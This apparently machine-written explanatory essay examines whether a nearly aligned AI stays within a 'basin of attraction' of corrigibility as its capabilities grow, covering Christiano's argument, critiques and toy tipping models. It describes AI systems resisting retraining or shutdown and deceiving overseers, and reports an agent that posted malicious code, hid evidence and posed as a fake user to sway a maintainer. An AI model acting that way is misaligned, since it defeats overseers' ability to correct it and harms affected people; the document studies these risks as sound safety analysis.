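# Capability gains and novel situations as ways an approximately aligned AI leaves its basin of attraction

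## Why a nearly aligned AI might correct itself

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nobody can yet write those goals down completely, or look inside a trained system and confirm that it has them. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort on approximately aligned systems, whose goals are close to the intended ones but not the same. The remaining error might persist, or grow as each AI system helps to build the next. It might also shrink, because an AI that is roughly on its developers' side helps them find and fix its flaws. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended this last possibility in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). It is harder to say whether the error would keep shrinking once the AI becomes much more capable, or acts in situations unlike anything in its training.

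An AI is corrigible if it is disposed to accept and assist correction, retraining and shutdown by its overseer, the person or group that is responsible for it and whose preferences it should serve. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the word more narrowly, for goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. Christiano uses it much more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him work out whether he built the right AI (and fix it if he did not), keep him informed about what they are doing, help him clarify what he wants, leave him in effective control of his resources, and make sure that later AI systems do the same.

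The term "basin of attraction" comes from the mathematics of changing systems, where it means the set of starting states from which a process returns to the same end state. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl. A ball released anywhere inside the bowl rolls to the bottom, but one pushed over the rim ends up somewhere else. For an AI, the ball's position represents the system's goals and dispositions, and the bottom of the bowl represents alignment. The slope represents the restoring pull, which is whatever reduces misalignment from inside the basin. (Making the picture exact requires a mathematical definition of the state and the rule that moves it.) The picture is misleading in that gravity acts on its own, whereas the restoring pull on an AI takes work. The AI has to report a flaw, and people have to understand the report and repair the flaw correctly. The pull disappears if either the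 AI or the people stop doing their part.

### Christiano's argument

The argument starts from act-based agents, which Christiano defined in an earlier post, *Act based agents*, as systems that choose each action according to the overseer's short-term preferences about it rather than a distant goal it might further. For example, a chess program's user might prefer to castle because it looks like the best move, might want to win the game, or might want a fulfilling life to which winning contributes a little. These preferences run from narrow to broad, and an act-based agent works near the narrow end. Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what separates narrow preferences from broad ones, or where along the range the useful properties disappear.

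One design of this type is the approval-directed agent. For each action it considers, it predicts how happy the overseer would say they were if it took that action, then picks an action with a high predicted score.

An overseer's present preferences include preferences about the AI. People want a machine to stop when they press the off button. They don't want it to lie to them, and they want to keep the power to change it. An AI that serves present preferences well will be corrigible without any mechanism designed specifically to make it so. It turns off because that is what the overseer prefers. If the overseer is on average unhappy with how corrigible the AI is, the AI has made a mistake about the overseer's preferences.

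In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro argued that almost all goal-directed systems will protect their goals from modification, since a system whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. Christiano replies that act-based agents are generally an exception, because they follow their overseer's views, including the overseer's view on whether they should protect their goals. Omohundro treated preferences about one's own goals as unusual, but Christiano suspects they will be typical of powerful AI, as they are of people.

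But the AI will know its overseer's preferences only roughly, and the argument works only if rough knowledge is enough. Christiano relies on some preferences being much easier to predict than others. An AI could be badly wrong about somebody's politics and taste in music and still know that a person pressing the off button wants the machine off. Christiano also thinks that judging whether a given plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing one that does, so an AI clever enough to deceive its overseer should have no trouble predicting that the overseer would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI, has suggested that such judgements only seem easy to humans. Christiano disagrees, and he adds that failures of prediction become less likely as an agent gets smarter, so if a near-future system predicts people well enough to be corrigible,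 its superintelligent successors should too.

By this step of the argument, a capability gain (an increase in what an AI can understand, plan or do) makes the basin safer. But the step covers only what the AI can predict, and it rests on the assumption that the AI still uses those predictions to choose its actions.

The last step, which concerns successors, produces the basin. An agent that builds other agents generally wants them to share its own preferences, so if it has picked up a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on, perhaps with new errors. A corrigible agent wants the agents it builds to share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

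Suppose a company has an AI research assistant that cares slightly too much about finishing quickly, and asks it to help train a replacement. An assistant that wanted to propagate its own preferences would build a replacement that also hurries. A corrigible assistant can work out that the company would want to know about the hurrying and report it, so the replacement hurries less. The replacement is also disposed to report its flaws, so the next round of repair starts from a smaller error. The kind of flaw and its exact size don't matter much, so long as the assistant is disposed to report it. This is why Christiano says that a whole neighbourhood of possible preferences leads to the same place. *Act based agents* had earlier described the right behaviour as lying within a huge crater of good-enough behaviours that all converge in the long run. *Corrigibility* contrasts walking along a balance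 beam, where any misstep means a fall, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep takes you a little way up the side and you come back down. If development is like the ravine, engineers can guard against failures as discrete events and needn't worry that every slight imperfection will compound.

### Corrigible only as a means

An AI could also accept correction because doing so currently serves its own long-term values, which happen to resemble its overseer's. This system might behave just like the act-based one, but Christiano thinks it is far more fragile, since a slight divergence in values is enough to make the AI and its overseer adversaries.

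Suppose an AI and its overseer agree about everything except how much weight to give to people not yet born, and the AI gives them somewhat more. The overseer notices and proposes to retrain it. By the AI's values, the retraining will make the future worse, because a powerful agent that now works for future people will work for them less. The disagreement is small, but if the AI expects to have a great deal of influence over a long time, even a small difference in weights matters a lot to it, and so does preventing the correction. Christiano sees the same weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine infers a person's goals from the person's behaviour and then pursues those goals. He considers it quite likely that the machine's method of inference will lead it to a slightly different answer from the one the person would reach on reflection, in which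 case the machine and the person again end up opposed.

The more recent paper *Corrigibility Transformation* opens with a similar worry, that many partially learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates to its goals. A half-trained system is approximately aligned almost by definition, so an AI can be close to the intended goals and have no tendency to get closer. Whether an AI is inside Christiano's basin depends on its disposition towards correction, so of two systems with errors of the same size, one can be inside the basin and the other outside.

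Yudkowsky meant something different by corrigibility. As Jeremy Gillen explains in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that somehow understands that it may be flawed, and therefore flags anything strange and avoids drastic actions. Its designers would have to get that property right from the outset and know that it was robust. They could then improve everything else by trial and error, but the property would not correct its own flaws. In Christiano's more ambitious proposal, corrigibility is supposed to help repair flaws in itself.

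### The conditions

Christiano warned that the essay was rambling and not at all formal, and he attached several conditions to its argument. All of these conditions are relevant to what happens when an AI becomes more capable.

He says that the systems will stay on the right path as long as they do not jump to a completely different part of the landscape. He also grants that, in the space of all possible minds, some "small" changes would surely send an agent off the edge. The designers' task is to keep the changes likely to occur during development within the ravine-like part of the space. The size of a change, in the ordinary sense, is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. Safety depends on the direction in which development tends to push, and a new training method or a sudden gain in skill may push in directions that earlier rounds never did.

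Self-correction also depends on the AI's values not drifting too far. Christiano's research programme involved amplification, which means building a more capable system by combining many less capable ones, and he expected the combined system's values to drift somewhat in the process. Corrigibility protects against this because the combined system will keep trying to notice and manage its own drift, unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. That exception is serious because a corrigible AI can help repair almost any fault in itself except the loss of its corrigibility, which also removes the means of repair.

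Christiano's largest concession, made in a parenthesis, is that his case for the robustness of corrigibility mostly applies on the training distribution, that is, to situations like those the AI met in training. He sets aside whether the learned behaviour holds up elsewhere. The most plausible remedy he offers is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them. In a postscript he goes further and accepts that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, its corrigibility can be unreliable in the same ways as anything else it learns, and cannot adequately protect against those failures.

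The postscript also records Yudkowsky's version of the worry, that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans and then develop extreme behaviour when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano disagreed because he expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than to be a rule it could later reconsider and reject. He may be right, but this was a guess about how machines that did not exist in 2017 would work internally, and he offered it more as a difference in assumptions than as a rebuttal.

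In *Act based agents*, Christiano had already described a further limit that *Corrigibility* does not mention. Agents of this type have only as much foresight as their users, so he wrote that the users must be roughly the AI's intellectual peers for it to act wisely. It seemed fine to him if a human needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI could make in seconds, and users could get help from other AI systems. He imagined human and machine abilities growing in parallel, and he meant the arrangement to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then. His claim therefore does not cover a capability gain that leaves the overseer far behind, even if the AI's dispositions stay the same. Gillen raises a different objection, which is that he expects testing and repair to remove the visible faults quickly and then stall before reaching the ones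 that matter.

### The overseer's own values

Even if all of those conditions hold and the AI converges on exactly what its overseer wants, the overseer may want the wrong things. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, pointed this out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The overseer and the corrigible AI together make up an agent, and that agent too has a distorted version of the values it ought to have. Dai assumes here that people can be wrong about their own values. Some of his examples are ordinary mistakes, such as giving too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology. Others concern how people change their minds. They take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, they reward each other for certainty, and the powerful among them choose advisers who tell them what they already think. Dai also worries about carelessness in new situations.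 People may not know which AI-generated experiences are safe to have, which modifications to make to themselves, or how to handle a message that an AI has optimised for persuasion.

A corrigible AI does not obviously fix any of this. Dai argues that to conclude the outcome will be good, one has to assume another basin of attraction around the overseer's true values, so that people and AI together drift towards those values from a distorted start. But if that basin exists, there is less reason to prefer corrigibility. Christiano's approach was appealing because approximate success would be enough. With a broad basin around human values, approximate success might also be enough for ambitious value learning, in which an AI tries to learn human values directly and act on them.

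Abram Demski, one of Dai's readers, guessed that the basin around human values is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, and that people who are careful enough will stay in the thick part. He thought it was harder to be wrong about broad principles of learning and thinking than about particular moral questions, and that good principles tend to expose the other errors. Dai answered that he saw little sign of such care, and estimated that about three people were then studying the problem in connection with AI. Another reader doubted that "true values" means anything unless there is a basin for reflection to converge on.

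The reply about lock-in would be the most useful response to my guess about what people in this dispute think, because it changes what someone making the corrigibility argument has to show.

On this reply, a mistaken overseer still has some hope of recovering, because a corrigible AI leaves them able to change course, whereas a value-learning AI might lock in its best guess for good. The basin around human values would then only need to be within reach. Dai objected that people with bad habits of reflection could lock in their mistakes with a corrigible AI's help, while a value-learning AI might at least let its developers inspect what it had learned about those habits and become alarmed. Neither side had much evidence. It seems clear, though, that the problem grows with capability, because a powerful AI would confront people with the exotic experiences and persuasive messages on Dai's list.

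### A basin that needs a capable AI

Roger Dearnaley argues that a basin leading to human values exists, at least for AI systems that start near enough. He starts from value learning, in which an AI treats human values as unknown and gathers evidence about them. Such a system converges on human values by design, provided its initial assumptions are not too badly wrong. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024) makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable and well-meaning AI will work out that it ought to become a value learner, even if nobody built it as one.

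He writes out the reasoning in 23 steps, from the AI's point of view. In outline, the AI recognises that it was built, and that its purpose is whatever its makers intended, or would have intended if they had known more. Its makers were fallible and had little experience of building such machines. Its way of choosing actions is therefore very probably not the one they would have wanted, so it should help to find a better one.

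Three requirements have to hold for this to work:

- The AI must be willing to change its own way of choosing actions, which Dearnaley calls *U*, and must stay willing after each change for as long as *U* is still flawed.
- Whatever process changes *U* must aim at what humans want. The AI has to understand that people would like it to be aligned, and it has to care.
- The changes must add up to progress, without leaving the basin along the way. Dearnaley regards this as a large and difficult research project, so the AI must be capable enough to contribute to one.

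If an AI uses *U* to judge whether to replace *U* with an alternative *U′*, the answer will always be no, since *U′* would sometimes choose differently. If it uses *U′*, the answer will always be yes. Neither answer helps show which is closer to what humans want. Dearnaley accepts that an unintelligent agent would consult *U* anyway and stay as it was. A more intelligent one, he argues, would notice that this was pointless and look at evidence about human values instead. On this argument, a capability gain can move an AI into the basin, whereas the usual fear is that it will move the AI out. When he questioned GPT-4, an OpenAI model now long out of date, it could reproduce most of the steps he tried but missed the point about *U* and *U′*. He judged it close to the basin but perhaps not inside.

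Understanding the argument does not oblige an AI to act on it, however. One reader objected that "purpose" can mean either why a thing was made or what it pursues, and that an AI could see the difference and keep pursuing its own objective. Dearnaley largely conceded this, agreeing that the hard part is consistently producing an AI that acts as if its purpose were to do what people want. He imagines a scale running from complete concern for the makers' interests to the self-interest of an evolved animal. An AI near the selfless end accepts that its remaining self-interest is a construction flaw and lets people remove it, while one near the other end agrees that it is a mistake but says it is fine with being one. The basin's edge is a balance point somewhere between them, from which an AI could go either way. A model that learns from human writing also picks up human self-interest.

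Greater capability supplies the understanding and research skill that Dearnaley's basin of attraction requires, but the AI must already care. Greater capability also makes mistakes more dangerous. Dearnaley's imagined AI observes that if a faulty update left it worse aligned than before, the new version might be powerful enough to endanger humanity.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano himself now thinks the near future is very dangerous. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and said in a statement that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts, and told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an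 AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

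His reasons are that developers train models to get high scores, which is not the same as training them to help, and that the models are learning to game the scoring. Field recounts an example he gave from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second identity, posing as a user of the software, to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. An overseer can't repair a flaw that the AI is working to conceal, and in this case the pull back toward alignment was missing.

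The 2017 argument assumes an AI that acts on its overseer's preferences, so a reader can accept the argument and still doubt that present training methods produce such an AI. In an interview a week after the lectures, Christiano, speaking for himself and not for the board, put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano*, a summary of the interview, that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In Patel's account, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while their capabilities are rapidly increasing.

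## What it means to leave a basin of attraction

An AI in a basin of attraction is like the walker at the bottom of Christiano's ravine, who recovers from small missteps. The AI could still leave the basin if a single change carried it too far, if the basin narrowed, if the pull back toward the bottom faded away, or if the basin moved faster than the AI could follow. An AI that becomes more capable could fail in any of these ways, and a precaution against one can be useless against another.

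### Four ways out

A sudden push moves a system out of its basin in one step, without changing the basin. For an AI, the push might be a round of training that greatly changes its goals, or an insight that leads it to rethink why it accepts correction. A system that stays in its basin through a hundred small errors, with time to recover after each, might leave it if they all happened at once.

The edge of the basin can also move inward while the AI's goals stay the same, if the AI comes to tolerate less correction of them. For example, the AI that gives slightly more weight to people not yet born might accept retraining while it has little influence but resist once it has a lot.

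*The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes a limit that is easy to confuse with the edge of the basin. As an AI becomes more capable, it could do more damage, so society tolerates a smaller chance of catastrophe and the permitted alignment error falls towards zero. This is a limit on how much error people can accept, not on how much they can repair. An AI could exceed the tolerable error and still help its overseer fix it, while a weak AI could be beyond correction and do little harm.

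A third way for an AI to leave the basin is for the restoring pull to weaken. The AI may report fewer of its flaws, or its work may become so hard to follow that people need months to understand a report, where they once needed a day. Errors that used to fade would then persist, and new ones would accumulate.

Finally, the target can move. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of an assistant that developers train to get users' consent before it takes any consequential action. At the time of training, consent means explicit approval. As the assistant becomes part of its users' lives, they start approving things they would once have refused, because it has cultivated their trust, which makes them easier to assist. It still gets approval every time, as it learned to, but respecting users' autonomy now requires more than that. Spizzirri argues that any fixed encoding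 of values will misfit the situations that a capable system's own operation creates, so on this account the trouble starts when the specification stops updating.

One capability gain could do several of these things at once. It could also strengthen the pull, since a more capable AI may be better at finding its own flaws.

### Never having been inside

In all four cases the AI starts inside the basin. But an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards may never have been in the basin, in which case the new conditions revealed an existing flaw rather than causing the misalignment.

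Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a system that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The frogs hardly ever come up, so the system looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But it will resist if the supervisor tries to remove the exception, so Byrnes suggested that it might be better described as 0% corrigible. The system already has this flaw, and a test that happened to involve frogs would reveal it.

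In Byrnes's other example, the system starts out corrigible and tends to adopt its supervisor's attitudes towards people. It reads some psychology and realises how much she loves her best friend. It comes to care about the friend too, and resolves to help the supervisor in everything unless she tries to hurt the friend. Learning has made the system stop being corrigible. Byrnes admitted that this was a made-up, anthropomorphic story, though he thought something like it could happen.

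Developers could try to tell the two apart by keeping a copy of the AI from before the capability gain and putting it in the new situation. If the old copy misbehaves too, the flaw was already there. This won't always work, because the old copy may be too weak to understand the situation or act on it. Some cases are also borderline. The AI that cares slightly more about future people let its overseer correct it while it was weak, so it was inside the basin in the mathematical sense. Christiano would say that it was never corrigible in his sense, and that its growing influence only revealed this.

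The distinction affects what developers should do. Better tests before deployment can catch a flaw the AI already has, but not one it acquires later. Developers can address later flaws by slowing the AI's change or correcting it faster.

### A worked model

A small model shows how the four routes interact. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers are measurements of a real AI. Let x be the AI's misalignment, with zero meaning that it wants exactly what its overseer wants it to want. Suppose that x changes at the rate

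v − r·x·(1 − x/b)

Here v is how fast the target moves away from the AI, r is the correction rate, and b is the edge of the basin. When the error x is small, the pull back is roughly r·x, so a larger error brings a stronger correction. The pull is strongest halfway to the edge and falls to zero at the edge. Beyond b it reverses and the error grows, as it would for an AI that resists correction.

The AI can settle down only where the pull exactly cancels the drift. Since the pull never exceeds r·b/4, there is no such place if v is larger than that. If v is smaller, there are two, at

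x = (b/2)·(1 ± √(1 − 4v/(r·b)))

The AI comes to rest at the lower value. The higher value is the edge that applies while the target is moving. Measuring time in months gives the following cases:

| Case | v | r | b | Fastest drift the AI can follow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still target | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Rests at 0, edge at 0.4 |
| Slow target | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Rests at about 0.059, edge at about 0.341 |
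| Fast target | 0.12 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | No resting place, passes 0.4 after about 10 months |
| Edge moves inward | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Resting place and edge meet at 0.1 |
| Pull weakens | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Resting place and edge meet at 0.2 |

With a still target, the AI stays in the basin after any push smaller than 0.4. With the slow target, it rests nearer the edge, and the edge has also moved closer, so a push of about 0.28 is enough to send it out. Halving either b or r brings the AI to the limit of what it can follow, and any further reduction in either removes the resting place.

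With the fast target, the AI leaves the basin even though it starts with no misalignment, the edge never moves and the correction rate never falls. If the target stopped in the ninth month, misalignment x would be about 0.3, still inside the edge at 0.4, and would return to zero. The same is true at every earlier moment, so a series of snapshots would show an intact basin right up to the end. Misalignment rises quickly at first, then takes more than seven of the ten months to rise from 0.1 to 0.3, at one point by only 0.02 a month. An observer could easily think the system was settling down.

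In the snapshots, a pause in the ninth month would still work, and so would faster correction. If r doubles to 2, the AI can follow a drift of up to 0.2, and at v = 0.12 it settles at about 0.074. If the drift and the correction rate both double, the resting place stays the same. So in this model, a capability gain does no harm if it speeds up drift and correction equally, but it is dangerous if it speeds up drift more.

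In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Abram Demski likewise thought that a system looking for mistakes in its own reasoning could correct itself if it eliminated them faster than it introduced new ones.

### Rate-induced tipping

In the mathematics of climate, the fast-target case is called rate-induced tipping: the resting state survives but moves too fast for the system to keep up with it. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from two other types of abrupt change in systems that depend on outside inputs. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations knock a system out of its resting state. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a changing input destroys the resting state or makes it unstable.

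One of their examples is a simple model of a planet's temperature that balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat and accounts for ice reflecting light. They shifted the reflectivity settings smoothly along the same path at different speeds. At a speed of 0.18 per year, the temperature strayed and then returned to its resting state, but at 0.19 it never returned. Both runs began and ended with the same settings, so comparing those settings would not have explained the different outcomes.

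The model of misalignment above has the same form as the simplest equation that Ashwin and colleagues analysed. The AI in the model can follow drift only up to 0.1, because the pull weakens well before the edge. Assuming that the pull keeps growing in proportion to distance all the way to the edge would give a limit of 0.4. Ashwin and colleagues found that the same assumption overestimates the limit in their equation by the same factor of four. So an engineer who measured how quickly an AI recovers from small errors, and who knew exactly where the edge was, could still overestimate the safe speed fourfold.

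Slow growth in capability is not sufficient for safety either. Whether the AI keeps up depends on v, the speed of the resting state, which equals the speed of the input multiplied by the resting state's sensitivity to it. Suppose an AI's capability, the input, grows by a steady 0.1 units a month. If each unit shifts the right behaviour by 0.5, then v is 0.05 and the AI keeps up. If the next unit opens up situations so new that it shifts the right behaviour by 1.2, then v is 0.12 and the AI leaves its basin, even though its capability is growing no faster than before.

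The result that bears most directly on Christiano's hope for a broad basin is an example Ashwin and colleagues constructed with one fast variable and one slow one. For any fixed input, every starting point leads back to the same resting state, so the basin has no edge. The system still breaks away from that state when the input changes too quickly. It would return once the input stopped changing, but an AI with real power could do permanent damage during a long excursion. A broad basin therefore helps a system recover from being pushed off its resting state, but does not by itself protect it from inputs that change too quickly.

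Some tipping points can be detected in advance, because a system that is about to lose its resting state usually recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly. Researchers have looked for this slowing in climate records. Ashwin and colleagues caution that there is no reason to expect such methods to work for noise-induced or rate-induced tipping in general, though they may work when the drift is steady. The drift in the misalignment model is steady, and recovery does slow, from a rate of 1 a month with a still target to 0.71 at v = 0.05 and 0.32 at v = 0.09. But developers would see this only if they measured recovery while the target was moving and v rose gradually. If v jumped straight from 0.05 to 0.12, they would have no time to notice a trend.

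Speed can also help, because a system may survive a dangerous range of conditions by passing through it quickly, as Ashwin and colleagues point out. Suppose that in the slow-target case the edge temporarily drops to 0.1, perhaps because developers have given the AI new powers before the matching safeguards, and then returns to 0.4. If the drop lasts one month, misalignment rises to only about 0.09 and then falls back. If it lasts longer than about two and a half months, the AI can no longer recover when the edge returns. This gives some support to people who would rather get through a risky stage quickly, provided that they know the stage will end.

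Researchers have since studied rate-induced tipping well beyond simple climate models. *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (2026) cites studies of ecological networks and of interactions between the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic's overturning circulation.

### An equation without an edge

Alignment could also erode without any tipping point. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something that people have to keep maintaining. They write τ (tau) for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and give its rate of change as

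(1 − τ)·T − τ·η·Δm

T is the share of human time spent steering AI systems and checking their work. Δm, the measurability gap, is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people minus the share whose results people can afford to check, or zero if that difference is negative. η (eta), the drift sensitivity, is how strongly a given gap reduces alignment. The gap tends to widen because more computing power keeps adding to what AI can do cheaply, while checking depends on human experience and on how long mistakes take to show.

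If T and the gap Δm stay constant, alignment settles at T/(T + η·Δm). With η set to 1 for illustration and T at 0.1, it settles at 0.5 when the gap is 0.1, at 0.2 when the gap is 0.4, and at 0.1 when the gap is 0.9. Raising T to 0.5 lifts those figures to about 0.83, 0.56 and 0.36. If people stop checking altogether (T = 0) while a gap remains, alignment decays exponentially towards zero. As long as some checking continues, a wider gap always means less alignment, but there is no threshold at which alignment suddenly collapses. If people later close the gap, alignment recovers, even from zero.

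The two models differ because they make opposite assumptions about a badly misaligned AI. In the equation of Catalini and colleagues, maintenance achieves most when alignment is worst, because there is most to repair. The equation assumes that the AI neither helps nor resists. In the basin model, the pull toward alignment weakens near the edge because the AI has stopped cooperating. If developers can always restore an earlier version of an AI whatever it wants, the smooth equation is more accurate. If a misaligned AI conceals its flaws, as the Claude agent in Christiano's GitHub example concealed its evidence, the basin model is more accurate, and repair gets harder as alignment gets worse.

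A small change to an equation can determine whether there is a threshold. Earlier in the same paper, Catalini and colleagues write the drift as η·Δm, without multiplying it by τ. With the other terms held fixed, this version has a threshold gap size, below which alignment rises and above which it falls.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race between capability and prevention in which an edge separates starting points that end in containment from those that end in a runaway. In its simulations, the hazard shrank by twenty orders of magnitude when the race began with low capability and high prevention, while a race that began with high capability and low prevention ended in a runaway. Such equations help work out what an assumption implies, but no choice of equations can establish whether real AI systems have an edge, because that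 depends on how the systems respond to correction.

### One argument or a million

All these models reduce alignment to one or two numbers, but a real AI can change in an enormous number of ways, and the basin has to hold for all of them. In a 2020 online discussion, Byrnes argued that this makes a broad basin unlikely, because something has to correct drift away from corrigibility in every one of perhaps a million directions. Each added direction makes it less probable that all of them are stable. If each of a million directions had an independent 99.9999% chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were would be only about 37%.

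Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the same reasoning would prove far too much. It would also imply that no AI will stay dangerous, because the AI would have to be pulled back towards dangerousness in a million directions. It could even cast doubt on 1 + 1 = 2, since this requires that 1 + 1 is not 3, not 4, and not any other number. In arithmetic a single proof covers every case, and Shah thinks the argument for corrigibility works the same way. An intelligent AI that wants to remain corrigible will avoid every harmful action for the same reason. He also noted that the glasses in his house are mostly intact, even though most ways of handling a glass would break it.

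Byrnes accepted that one argument can cover a million directions. If developers had a perfect meter for corrigibility and repeatedly adjusted a model to improve its reading, he would readily believe that the model would stay corrigible, however many directions it could move in. But no such meter exists, so the AI has to monitor itself. To do that, it must understand corrigibility, want it, and know its own workings well enough to preserve it. A change could escape this monitoring, damage it, or alter what the AI thinks corrigibility means.

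Shah is right that counting directions proves little on its own, and Byrnes himself came to describe the million "ands" as a way of demanding a good reason for stability. The remaining dispute is about how far Shah's single reason applies. It covers changes that the AI foresees and can refuse. One participant compared such a change to a pill that would make you slightly more willing to commit murder, which you would decline. Byrnes answered that most changes aren't like this. Somebody reads an article about a comatose patient, starts thinking about consciousness, and ends up with slightly different views about killing. They could not have refused the change, because they didn't know what they would think until they had thought it, and afterwards they may not want their old views back. Shah's argument is therefore weakest for capability gains, because they bring new knowledge.

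Another participant distinguished two claims that people conflate when they talk about basins. The first is that an already corrigible AI will stay corrigible, and the second is that a partly corrigible AI will help its makers make it fully corrigible, with no dead ends nearby. Shah found the distinction helpful. He partly agreed that a basin is less plausible when there are more directions, but he saw no reason to expect developers to get the definition of corrigibility wrong in a huge number of different ways. Byrnes doubted even the first claim, at least until someone finds a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it learns.

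An AI may leave its basin because correction is too weak in just one direction. In Ashwin and colleagues' analysis, a system falls furthest behind in the direction where its correction is slowest. Suppose an AI's target drifts at 0.05 a month in each of two directions, and the monthly correction rate is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the pull toward the target is proportional to distance, the AI would trail by 0.05 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. If the basin's edge were at 0.4 in both directions, the AI would leave through the second, even while every measurement in the first looked excellent.

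Shah expects goals to become more stable as agents become more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain is in serious trouble, he said, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes did not deny that a sufficiently intelligent AI might keep its goals stable, but he asked whether it would learn to do so before it became able to do great harm if they drifted.

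## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Byrnes's question about timing has a well-known pessimistic answer, which is that dangerous skill comes first because the world teaches skill and does not teach goals. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, gave this answer in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky included it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and Nate Soares devoted an essay to it. Both put it as a slogan: capabilities generalize further than alignment. (In machine learning, a system generalizes if it keeps working in situations unlike those it met in training.)

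Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is about what training produces, not whether planning works in more places than honesty. Suppose developers train an AI on many varied tasks with human feedback, hoping the same process will produce both broad competence and good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce the competence, but with goals that only looked right on those tasks. In situations the developers never considered, the AI would then competently pursue something they never intended.

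### The argument in four steps

Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world corrects false beliefs and failed plans, in almost every domain and whatever the AI is trying to achieve.
2. Nothing outside the AI corrects its goals in the same way.
3. Many different kinds of training therefore produce the same good reasoning, but they leave open what the reasoning is for.
4. A good reasoner with almost any goal will find that shutdown and retraining get in the way of it, so better reasoning works against the restraints that training added.

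If an AI predicts that a bridge will stand and the bridge falls, the error is obvious, and training can adjust whatever produced the prediction. *AGI Ruin* adds that training can correct faulty ways of thinking as well as single mistakes. An AI with a bad method of forming beliefs makes bad predictions in many areas, and a change that repairs the method tends to fit with everything else the AI has learned.

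Goals have no test of this kind. An AI that wants to fill the universe with diamonds and an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi can be equally good at astrophysics. Each can examine its goal, find it consistent and decide to keep it. If the developers wanted the diamond AI but got the one that wants to calculate pi, the wrong goal won't make any astrophysics experiment fail.

Soares describes good reasoning as an "attractor well", or basin of attraction. Many kinds of training teach lessons about thinking accurately, and a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many facts about counting apples. But a system can fall all the way into this well while pursuing almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparably strong well that would pull it toward the goals people want. He therefore accepts that powerful AI systems will have a broad basin of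 attraction, but for competence rather than alignment.

The step about restraints starts from Yudkowsky's line that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, as does a robot with nearly any other goal. Yudkowsky compares training such a system to accept shutdown with training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system may give that answer reliably on its training problems, but he expects it to apply its general grasp of arithmetic to new ones. He adds that MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without also trying to cause the shutdown.

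Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems readily learn to pursue an objective that the staff describe in English. They learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, which is meant to make them accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, which is meant to make them avoid drastic side effects. They also answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems becomes able to reason far beyond its training. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it still follows that lesson because wishful thinking leads to failure everywhere. But it starts to avoid shutdown despite its training, using deception if that helps.

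Soares presents this as the default outcome. He thinks working out how to aim an AI is a scientific problem of fairly ordinary difficulty, and he is pessimistic mostly because he believes almost nobody is working on it. Both writers also support the argument with an analogy to human evolution, though the four steps don't depend on it.

### Two bad habits

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, restated the argument in August 2026 in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. He doesn't claim the argument is original, but his main example is clearer than anything in the 2022 versions.

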